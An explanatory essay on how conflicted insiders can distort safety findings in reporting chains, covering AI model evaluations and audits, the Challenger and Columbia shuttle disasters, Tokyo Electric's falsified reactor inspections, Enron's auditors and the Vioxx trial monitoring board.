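# Conflicted insiders in the reporting chain of safety assessments

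## How a safety finding reaches decision-makers, and where it can be changed

A safety assessment is a test or study of how dangerous a product or system is, together with the report on the results. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and AI companies all do these assessments before they release something new to the public. The people who run the tests seldom decide what to do about the results. A finding passes through a series of people and steps, called the reporting chain, before it reaches the decision-makers or the readers of the published version.

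Many people in a reporting chain have a conflict of interest, meaning an interest such as pay, shares, a future job or a personal tie that could interfere with their duty to report accurately. They are conflicted insiders whether or not the conflict affects what they report, so the term does not imply wrongdoing. AI companies have many such people because the company that tests a model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot) also earns money by releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "structural conflict of interest" and lists pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early among its effects.

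### The path of one finding

In a hypothetical case, a company is six weeks from releasing a model when its testers find that the model, given good tools, breaks into a simulated office network in four out of ten attempts.

A safety finding exists only because somebody chose to look for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced AI models, describes a two-stage process. Company teams first test whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. If it does, they add protections and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Whoever sets the threshold and picks the tests therefore strongly influences whether the second stage happens. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute says it wants to define beforehand which results count as crossing a threshold, which would stop anyone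 from moving the threshold after seeing the score. The institute also found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a company could test only the area its model is bad at and publish an accurate, reassuring score.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies routinely do something close to this, designing evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. It attributes this to incentives and organisation, not to incompetence among individual staff. The most important interest at this step is in meeting the launch date, and the manager who approves the testing budget may well have promised that date.

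Once testing starts, the conflict of interest mostly affects how much time testers get. The AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks for a light round of automated tests, including checking and write-up. The most thorough testing, in which specialists attack the model as an adversary would, can take several weeks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. Scores also depend on effort, because testers get more out of a model when they write better prompts, add software tools or retrain it for the task. A team that stopped after two days might therefore have seen no break-ins and honestly reported that. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI, wrote after resigning that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", according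 to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Next, an analyst has to decide what four out of ten means. The simulated network may have been easier than a real one, and a criminal may lack the testers' tools. Analysts can honestly disagree about this, and they can also reason badly. The Frontier Model Forum lists some common flaws: treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, keeping only the data that support a conclusion, relying on unchecked assumptions, and underestimating attackers.

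The analyst draws a salary from the company and may own shares in it. At a company heading for a stock-market listing, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described OpenAI in August, an alarming report could cost staff who own shares a lot of money. Loyalty to colleagues can also affect the analyst's judgment. Brundage and colleagues point to psychological research on groupthink, in which members of close teams suppress their own doubts and jointly explain warnings away. Loyalty to a cause can bias an analyst in either direction. An analyst who believes the model will speed up medical research has a reason to play the finding down, and one whose reputation rests on discovering dangers has a reason to play it up. Both have conflicts of interest, but only the first analyst's bias serves the company's revenue and timetable.

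The team then writes in a draft that the model broke into the network in four of ten attempts and that better tools might raise that figure. Managers, lawyers and communications staff comment on the draft. The managers want to protect the launch, and perhaps their own chances of promotion. The lawyers worry that a plaintiff will quote the sentence in court, and the communications staff worry about bad press. All of them can also improve the draft. A lawyer may notice that a paragraph would teach readers how to carry out the attack, and a press officer may rewrite an unreadable passage clearly.

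Executives sign off, often based on a summary. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal advisory group recommends protections, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. (OpenAI was preparing another version by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).) The people who can approve a launch are usually also responsible for the company's income.

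One remedy is to divide the roles. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments on general-purpose AI (GPAI) that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It outlines an arrangement in which the heads of research and product are responsible for the risk, an executive with no responsibility for research or product monitors it, and an internal auditor or similar officer assures the board that the process is adequate. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that a board needs to hear from both the chief risk officer and the chief auditor, because the first reports how large the risk is and the second tells the board how far to trust that report. Internal auditors are still employees, however, and Gomez and colleagues find that although in-house teams expose fewer secrets than an outside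 firm would, they raise more doubts about independence.

The last step is publication, which may take the form of a system card or a risk report. An AI company publishes a system card with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is a company's written argument about how much risk its models pose, and it covers more than one test or launch. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces the same route through the companies' own governance documents and places "selective disclosure" just before the public text. Officials and the public may receive different versions. Signatories of the Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office an unredacted report, unless national security law requires redactions. The public receives a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The European Commission notes that these safety commitments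 apply only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence when outside evaluators test, what they test and what they publish. An evaluator who hopes for access to the next model, or for a job at the company, could lose that chance by reporting findings bluntly.

### Distortion, honest error and proper editing

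The hypothetical finding could go missing in six ways. The first is narrow scope, where the company never tests attacks on networks or tests them only with poor tools. This distortion is the hardest to detect afterwards because there is no earlier version to compare with the published one.

A company can report results selectively, for example by running five tests and reporting only the three that went well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, uses the scientists' term "file-drawer" risk for evaluations that are never published. It also asks whether the published scores came from the version of the model that the company released. One technical remedy it mentions is to publish a digital fingerprint of a secret test plan in advance, so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered the plan. The Code of Practice requires all results relevant to understanding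 the risk, plus at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the company from picking five flattering samples.

A finding can be softened by changing "four of ten attempts" to "some capability in limited settings". An editor could defend every word of the new phrase, but the reader no longer has the number needed to judge the danger. A finding can also be delayed until it is useless, as when it reaches the executives a week after launch. When outside evaluators test models already on sale, the Code of Practice allows a company to hold up publication for at most 30 business days from the day it learns of the findings, with exceptions for cases such as a disclosure that would itself increase the risk. Sometimes the finding is removed entirely. Other times, the full report contains the doubts but the summary omits them. The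 writers can then truthfully say that they disclosed everything, while executives who read two pages out of two hundred never learn that better tools might raise the success rate.

All of these distortions can occur without anyone lying. Someone who deliberately falsifies a finding knows the result and reports another. Sincere but biased judgement is harder to identify. An analyst may discount the break-ins because the simulated network was unrealistically weak, and may be right. But the judgement looks biased if the same analyst would not have raised this objection had the model failed to get in. Penalties for lying do not apply to people who believe what they wrote. Auditors also find deceit harder to rule out than error. Brundage and colleagues, who propose four levels of assurance for outside audits, say auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest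 level. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

Many edits to a safety report are legitimate. Testers make arithmetic mistakes, and companies should be able to point them out. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing an auditor's conclusions. Redaction, the removal of information from a report before others see it, can keep instructions for an attack away from criminals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows redactions to protect details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with.

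The Code of Practice lets companies remove "sensitive commercial information" from public summaries. A bad safety result is highly commercially sensitive, so this exemption could be used to leave it out. A practical test is whether an edit changes what a reader would conclude about the danger. If it does, the editor should be able to name the error it corrects or the harm it prevents, and someone without a stake in the launch should be able to see the original.

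### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and tests catch 90% of unsafe models and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are unsafe, and the tests flag 90 of those and miss 10. If everyone reports honestly, 910 models receive a "safe" report, and 10 of them (1.1%) are unsafe.

Now put an editor between the testers and the reader, and let the editor turn some of the alarms into "safe" reports.

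| Share of alarms removed | "Safe" reports | Unsafe models among them | Chance that a model reported "safe" is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| One in ten | 919 | 19 | 2.1% |
| Half | 955 | 55 | 5.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If the editor removes a share *s* of the alarms, the chance of danger behind a "safe" report is (10 + 90*s*) / (910 + 90*s*). Removing one alarm in ten nearly doubles that chance, and removing all of them returns it to the original 10%, as if nobody had run a test. A reader who does not know about the editor will still believe the chance is 1.1%, whatever the value of *s*.

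Better tests help little when someone filters the results before they are reported. Suppose the company improves its tests until they catch 99% of unsafe models. With honest reporting, the chance that a model reported as safe is actually unsafe falls from 1.1% to about 0.1%. With an editor who removes half the alarms, it falls only from 5.8% to 5.3%. Past a certain point, money spent on better tests is wasted unless someone also makes sure the results are reported honestly.

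Safety tests sometimes raise false alarms, and an editor who removed only those would make the report more accurate. Assuming that tests never raise them therefore makes the editor's work look worse than it sometimes is. But an editor who owns shares in the company has a reason to see real warnings as false alarms, and readers cannot tell from the finished report which deletions were justified.

### Four safeguards

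In an independent review, people check an assessment whose result does not affect their pay, careers or access. To support such reviews, Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties.

An audit trail records who wrote, altered or approved each part of an assessment, and is protected from later change. The dated changelog that the Code of Practice requires is weaker, because it explains updates to a finished report and can leave out what happened to the drafts.

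A disclosure rule requires companies or individuals to tell readers or an authority about conflicts, methods, edits or findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that companies with outside assessors working inside them publish which of the assessors' recommendations they will adopt and why they are declining the others. Disclosure can also degenerate into publishing reassuring figures that do little for actual safety, which *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses as "safetywashing".

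Protected reporting lets staff bypass the normal reporting chain when the problem lies within it. It protects whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger outside that chain, from dismissal, demotion or legal action by their employer.

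## Warnings that stopped below the top: NASA and Tokyo Electric, 1986 to 2003

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised the American space agency NASA not to launch in the cold. The officials who made the final launch decision did not hear about this advice. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, later questioned most of those involved. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) prints enough of their testimony to follow the warning almost hour by hour.

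### The night before the launch

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing every joint between them. When the motor lit, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rubber had to spring outward in a fraction of a second to fill the gap, but cold rubber springs back slowly. The Rogers Commission describes a 1985 bench test in which Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had still not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch, in January 1985, had taken place with the rings at 53°F (12°C), and afterwards Thiokol found soot behind the first ring in two of the joints between segments.

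Thiokol's engineers in Utah spent the afternoon of 27 January preparing a case for delaying the launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, told them that engineers, not programme managers, should make this decision. They first raised their concerns at 5:45 p.m. in a call with the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the booster contract. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested warning the next level up. His superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into.

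The main call, with 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida, began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer, so that the shuttle would stay within the temperature range in which it had already flown. An October 1985 launch weakened the case for waiting, because it had also left soot behind the first ring, at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, replied that the cold launch had left much more soot, and that it was blacker, but he could not quantify the danger when asked.

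Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, did not accept the reasoning. In one widely quoted account, he asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Mulloy told the commission that he might have used some of those words while objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster programme manager, at first stood by his engineers, then asked for five minutes off the line.

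The caucus was meant to last five minutes but took thirty. Boisjoly, using photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson, using a sketch of the joint, kept arguing against the launch until both concluded that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers then decided among themselves to recommend launch. They relied partly on a test in which a ring had sealed even with an eighth of an inch cut out of it, and partly on the second ring as a backup. NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup in December 1982, because tests showed that the second ring could fail to seal as the joint bent.

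Lund later told the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that the booster would fail, and it couldn't. When evidence is thin, the decision depends on whether engineers are asked to prove safety or danger, and no shuttle had ever flown in such cold.

When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its line during the argument in Utah, so as far as the NASA participants could tell, the contractor had simply reconsidered. Thiokol confirmed the recommendation in a signed fax.

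### How the warning shrank on its way up

NASA sorted the people responsible for a launch into four levels. Contractors were at Level IV and Marshall's project managers at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, was Level II, and Jesse Moore, an associate administrator at headquarters, was Level I. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that the seals were a Level III matter that had been settled at that level, and Reinartz confirmed that he had made the decision not to take it higher.

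At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Lucas saw the fax but passed nothing on, because he was outside the reporting chain for launches. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and the head of the launch site all told the commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

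Written reports had been losing information in much the same way for at least a year. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol and Marshall warned in an 18-page analysis that low temperature made leaks more likely. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall had cut this analysis to one chart for the Level I review, listing the risk as acceptable and leaving out temperature. That summer, after hot gas burned through the first ring in another joint and damaged the second, Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until someone dealt with the problem. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's. NASA's rules required him to tell Level II about the constraint, but neither Level II nor Level I learned of it.

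In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to mark the seal problem as closed, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the internal request, was asked why and answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy and a colleague testified that this entry was a mistake and had kept the problem from coming up as an open constraint at Challenger's review.

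Because of all this filtering, nobody had a complete set of temperature data. On the eve of the launch, managers compared temperatures only for the flights with seal damage and saw no pattern. The commission included the undamaged flights and counted damage on three of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than 1 in 250. Part of the pattern could come from a harsher leak test, introduced in 1984, which also made damage more common. But among the 15 flights after that change, the chance would still be only about 1 in 90. Boisjoly had been right, and NASA and Thiokol already had the numbers NASA wanted from him in their files.

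The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) disputes that communication was the underlying failure. The committee blamed years of poor technical decisions, and noted that headquarters had received a detailed briefing on seal damage in August 1985 and let the shuttle keep flying. It found no evidence that middle managers had suppressed anything they thought significant, or that telling Aldrich and Moore about the teleconference would have changed the outcome. Thomas testified that he would not have launched had he known, but he said this after the accident had killed seven people.

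The committee is persuasive about the damage in general, which NASA's top officials knew about and tolerated. Its argument about the cold is weaker, because the conclusions of the August briefing did not mention temperature, and Moore and Aldrich had never heard that Thiokol was worried about it.

### What Thiokol stood to lose

Thiokol had been NASA's only supplier of these boosters since 1973. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*, analysts put Thiokol's yearly revenue from the agency at $300 million to $400 million. In late December, NASA had announced that it would later invite competitors to bid, and about two weeks before the launch it had begun negotiating with Thiokol over a contract for another 60 flights. A company spokesman said that no rival could take business away for at least five years, and that one could argue "both ways" about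 the effect of the talks.

He had a point, since a booster failure would hurt Thiokol, but the contract put little financial pressure on the company before an accident. A 442-page study quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986) found that NASA had never penalised Thiokol for seal problems in flight and that the company remained eligible for an incentive fee of about $75 million, close to the maximum. The accident also cost Thiokol less than one might expect. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1988), a review by Congress's audit office, records that Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees on condition that NASA not formally find it responsible, while the estimated cost of its enlarged contract rose from $594 million to $1,367 million.

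The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's displeasure had made much difference to him. The record cannot settle his motives, but it shows that the managers changed their recommendation within about an hour of their customer rejecting it, without any new data on cold seals. NASA's managers had a conflict of interest too. The House committee found that the agency's goal of 24 flights a year had put pressure on everyone, and accepted that Congress had helped create that pressure.

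### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reviewed the records for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and came to doubt that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had fallen into what she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers met a small departure from what the design allowed, studied it, judged it tolerable and flew again. They took the successful flight as evidence that they had been right, and judged the next, slightly larger departure against the new baseline. People who followed the rules at every step could therefore end up accepting something that would have horrified them at the start.

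Much of the record fits the view that engineers and managers alike gradually came to accept the seal damage. The designers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second flight burned away 0.053 inches of one, Thiokol calculated that damage could never exceed 0.090 inches and showed that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA treated the 0.005-inch difference as a safety margin. In April 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches, and the flights continued. Boisjoly, an engineer, told the commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, and an engineer drafted the request to close the problem. Mulloy ordered a full review of past seal damage in early 1985, which seems unlikely if he was trying to hide it.

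Vaughan's theory explains the evening before the launch less well. Thiokol's engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal and were telling their customer so. Vaughan answers that the participants were still following their usual customs, in which an engineer needed numbers to win an argument and a problem solved at one level stayed there. Those customs explain Marshall's scepticism, and perhaps the silence when Reinartz asked for objections. They explain less well why Reinartz kept the matter from Aldrich after his own deputy had advised him to raise it, or why Mulloy never reported the launch constraint although the rules required it. Habit explains how the danger came to look ordinary over several years, but pressure from an important customer seems to have mattered more that night.

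### A safety office paid by the people it checked

Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned them in many hours of testimony. At Marshall, the head of safety and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, whose department was developing the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer oversaw safety with a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle and another a tenth. Marshall's safety staff shrank while the number of flights rose. Nobody there analysed the trend in seal damage, although the centre's own quality director said afterwards that the data "jumps off the page". In 1983 NASA had also stopped requiring Level III to report most safety problems to Level II.

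The commission recommended a safety office independent of the programmes, under an associate administrator who would report directly to the head of NASA. NASA created the office and hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to lead it. However, most of the people who did the daily safety work stayed at the centres, and the programmes they checked still paid for much of that work.

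On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and struck its left wing. The shuttle disintegrated during its return on 1 February, again killing seven people. The foam's history closely resembled that of the O-rings. The design did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on more than 80% of the flights for which photographs existed, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get military images of the wing. Managers refused because the engineers could not show that the images were necessary, and without images the engineers could not show that the wing was damaged. The investigators pointed out that engineers had once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe.

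The investigation board concluded that the new safety office had changed the organisation chart but not who controlled the money. Headquarters could set safety policy, but it had no direct authority over safety staff at the centres, and a programme manager who paid for their work could decide how much of it to buy. The board therefore asked for a technical authority that headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. This authority would own the engineering requirements and decide on every waiver, so Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint under such an arrangement.

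NASA opened an engineering and safety centre in Virginia in 2003 to run tests and analyses independently of the programmes, and set up the technical authority under its chief engineer in 2005. It soon moved much of that authority back to the centres, but kept the funding separate from the programmes and gave dissenters a formal route to the administrator. The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety opposed the launch of the shuttle Discovery because of the risk from foam. Unlike Moore and Aldrich, Administrator Michael Griffin had heard his specialists' objections when he decided to launch. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that does not show that Griffin was right, just as earlier safe flights had not shown that the O-rings were sound.

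### Tokyo Electric

The warning at NASA got lost inside the reporting chain, but an inspector in Japan went outside the chain and took his to the government. Kei Sugaoka worked for General Electric, which inspected reactors for the Tokyo Electric Power Company. In 1989 he found cracks in the steam dryer of a reactor at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. By his account, Tokyo Electric had the inspectors edit the cracks out of a video meant for the government.

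Sugaoka reported this to the Japanese authorities in July 2000, after General Electric had laid him off. The officials handling the case gave Tokyo Electric his name and asked the company about the allegations. The nuclear regulator, which took over the case in 2001, had its own conflict of interest because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The public did not learn of the allegations until two years after Sugaoka reported them.

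On 29 August 2002 the regulator and Tokyo Electric announced 29 suspected cases of falsified or concealed inspection results, involving 13 reactors at three power stations and going back to the 1980s. The company's chairman and president resigned. That autumn it emerged that staff had also rigged leak tests on the containment vessel of a Fukushima reactor in 1991 and 1992 by pumping in air to hide a leak.

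Vaughan's account fits part of the Tokyo Electric case. Japanese rules set no standard for how much cracking an ageing part could safely have, so any reported crack might have meant a costly repair or shutdown. Staff who considered a crack harmless could persuade themselves that hiding it did no damage. But Tokyo Electric's staff went further than NASA's. Mulloy and Reinartz left things out because they thought the matter was settled, whereas editing a video or pumping air into a leaking vessel is deliberate falsification. An independent safety office helps when managers misjudge a risk in good faith. To catch staff who forge test results, the office also needs original records that they cannot alter and informants whose names it keeps secret.

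By mid-April 2003 Tokyo Electric had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. In October Japan introduced a standard for judging cracks in working reactors, which removed one of the main reasons for hiding them.

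## Auditors and trial monitors with money at stake, 2000 to 2007

NASA's safety staff depended on the programmes they checked for much of their budget. Outside checkers can also depend on money from those they check. American law requires every listed company to have an independent accounting firm audit its accounts, but the company pays the firm. Large drug trials usually have a board of outside specialists who watch for harm to patients, and the drug maker often pays the board. The collapse of the energy company Enron and the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx made both arrangements look much weaker.

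### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron from 1985 until January 2002. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services such as consulting. An auditor who upset Enron's managers could therefore cost the firm about $52 million a year. Soon after Enron collapsed, the Congressional Research Service (2002) asked whether the consulting work had compromised Andersen's independence.

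Enron used partnerships with outside investors to keep debts and losses out of its own accounts. Accounting rules allowed this only if, among other conditions, outsiders contributed at least 3% of a partnership's capital and stood to lose the money. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*, filed against seven accountants, describes how the partnership Chewco fell short of the 3%. Chewco paid $383 million for its stake in another Enron partnership, so it needed $11.49 million of outside money at risk. But the other partnership had put about $6.6 million into reserve accounts that protected the outside money, so the amount at risk was only about 1.3% of the capital. In November 2001 Enron brought the two partnerships back into its accounts, which cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million and raised its debt for 2000 by $628 million. Enron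 filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

A committee of Enron's board concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities, according to CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen had earned $5.7 million from advice on how to account for Enron's partnerships, so its auditors were checking accounting treatments that the firm had helped to choose. Andersen (2002) admitted an error of judgement over one partnership but replied that Enron had withheld critical information about others. A memo reported by the Los Angeles Times (2002) supports Andersen's claim about Chewco, because the auditors first saw some of the relevant documents in November 2001. The defence fails for a group of partnerships called the Raptors, because Andersen's specialists had understood them well enough to oppose them.

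### The specialist Enron wanted replaced

Carl Bass worked in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's audit teams on difficult accounting questions. CNN/Money (2002) reported that in December 1999 he objected to Enron's practice of using one derivative (a contract whose value depends on the price of something else) to offset the risk of another. In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report on a deal with the video-rental chain Blockbuster, but Enron's accounting did not change.

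Bass's most serious objections concerned the Raptors, which let Enron avoid reporting losses on its investments. Enron backed some of these arrangements with its own shares, so they were likely to fail if its share price fell. When two Raptors could not cover their losses, Enron proposed that the healthier ones make up the difference. Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules* describes testimony that Bass and his colleague John Stewart concluded Enron would still have to report the entities separately, but that the audit team, led by David Duncan, disregarded them. According to the testimony, the team later approved a different fix, which Bass also opposed because he thought it had no substance.

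The specialists could advise Duncan, but he made the decisions and was also the partner responsible for keeping Enron happy. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* quotes Duncan's lawyer as saying that Enron officials complained to Duncan about Bass. One Andersen executive's handwritten note, printed in Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*, reads "Client sees need to replace Carl". Bass wrote that he was perplexed about how Enron even knew he had been consulted about the Raptors. His unit took him off Enron matters after the company complained in March 2001. He had already lost a role in auditing an Enron subsidiary in 1999 because, he testified, the company found him "too rule-oriented".

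The audit team in Houston wrote memos stating that Bass supported parts of the Raptor accounting that he had opposed. The team corrected the memos in the autumn of 2001, as Enron was collapsing. Until then, anyone checking the file would have found a specialist's approval where he had objected. It is unclear whether the team had lied or misunderstood him. The incorrect memos were worse than leaving his advice out, because a reader might have asked about a missing opinion.

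Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents that autumn. The Justice Department charged the firm with obstruction of justice, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge gave the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies.

AP's *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* describes Bass as a hero to many accountants, but the Texas licensing board decided that he had broken professional standards in his own Enron work and took away his licence. He was still fighting the decision nearly a decade after Enron collapsed.

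### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Enron's directors had received some warning. In presentations from May 1999 and May 2000, listed as exhibits in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-511*, Andersen showed the board's audit committee which areas of Enron's financial reporting carried high risk. The 2000 presentation also summarized Andersen's fees. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, Congress gave audit committees much more responsibility.

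| What the Act requires | The weakness it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors may not sell audit clients bookkeeping, computer-system design, valuations and several other services | The firm has less income to lose and checks less of its own work | Tax advice and some other services remain legal if the audit committee approves |
| The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave a client after five years | Partners grow close to the managers they check | The firm itself can stay for decades |
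| A firm must wait a year before auditing a company whose top executives or chief accountants worked on its audit | Auditors may go easy on a future employer | Less senior jobs are exempt |
| Independent directors on the audit committee hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers choose who checks them | Directors may still rely on those managers for advice |
| The chief executive and finance chief personally certify financial reports and the controls that bring them information | Executives can say that nobody told them | They can honestly certify something false if staff deceive them |
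| Auditors must keep their working papers, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring 20 years in prison | Evidence disappears | A false memo remains false however long a firm keeps it |
| Listed companies may not punish staff who report suspected fraud, and audit committees must accept anonymous complaints | Warnings get stuck inside the reporting chain | Courts disagreed until 2014 on whether this protected employees of outside contractors such as audit firms |

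The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and write their standards. A rule the board issued in 2004 comes closest to addressing what happened to Bass. Audit teams must record any disagreement with specialists they consult about significant matters, and how they resolved it. The rule originally gave teams 45 days after the audit report to complete the file, and amendments adopted in 2024 shortened this to 14 days. After the deadline, they may not delete anything, so they can no longer quietly replace a memo, and any addition must carry a date, a name and a reason. The rule does not prevent a team from writing a false memo in the first place.

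Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for altering past audit work after obtaining stolen information about which audits the oversight board would inspect. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the board's employees had leaked such information while looking for a job at KPMG.

The biggest remaining weakness is that the audited company still pays for the audit. Andersen would have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose even if Enron had bought no other services in 2000. The new audit committees give managers somewhat less control over that money, but an auditor who wants to keep the client still has a reason to be agreeable. Later experiments tested how strongly such incentives affect auditors' judgement. The Act also does not stop a firm from reassigning a specialist whom a client dislikes.

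### How a trial monitoring board works

In 1999 the drug company Merck was selling Vioxx, a new arthritis painkiller, and wanted to show that it was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. To test this, Merck's VIGOR trial gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen.

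In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor their doctors know who is taking which drug, because that knowledge could affect how they report symptoms. A data monitoring board, usually a few doctors and a statistician, therefore looks at the results for each group while the trial is running to see whether one of the drugs is killing people. The board discusses the results in private, because a company that knew them could change the trial in its own favor. It then advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial.

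The board also has to avoid overreacting to chance. If two drugs are equally safe and the board compares them five times, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Boards therefore often require stronger evidence at early checks, though many accept weaker evidence of harm.

VIGOR's board had less privacy than this arrangement requires. National Public Radio (NPR) investigated the board in June 2006, and the blog post *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR Trial* (2006) quotes the findings at length. A Merck employee wrote the minutes and attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and so was present when the board discussed the heart data. A lawyer for Merck said that the employee's presence had not stifled discussion.

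At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board saw that heart problems were becoming more common among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen. It decided that the problems did not justify stopping the trial but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When the board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, the company proposed counting only heart problems reported by a date one month before the trial ended, and he agreed.

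Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck shares when he became chair. Soon after agreeing to the cut-off, while some patients were still taking their drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day, or $60,000 in all. The contract was probably the larger interest, since Merck's shares fell by about 27% in a day when it eventually withdrew Vioxx, which would have cost a holding of that size about $20,000. Weinblatt told NPR he had always used his independent medical judgement and that the board had finished its work when he signed. A second board member, David Bjorkman, first said he had not spoken for Merck during the trial, then checked his records and found that he had.

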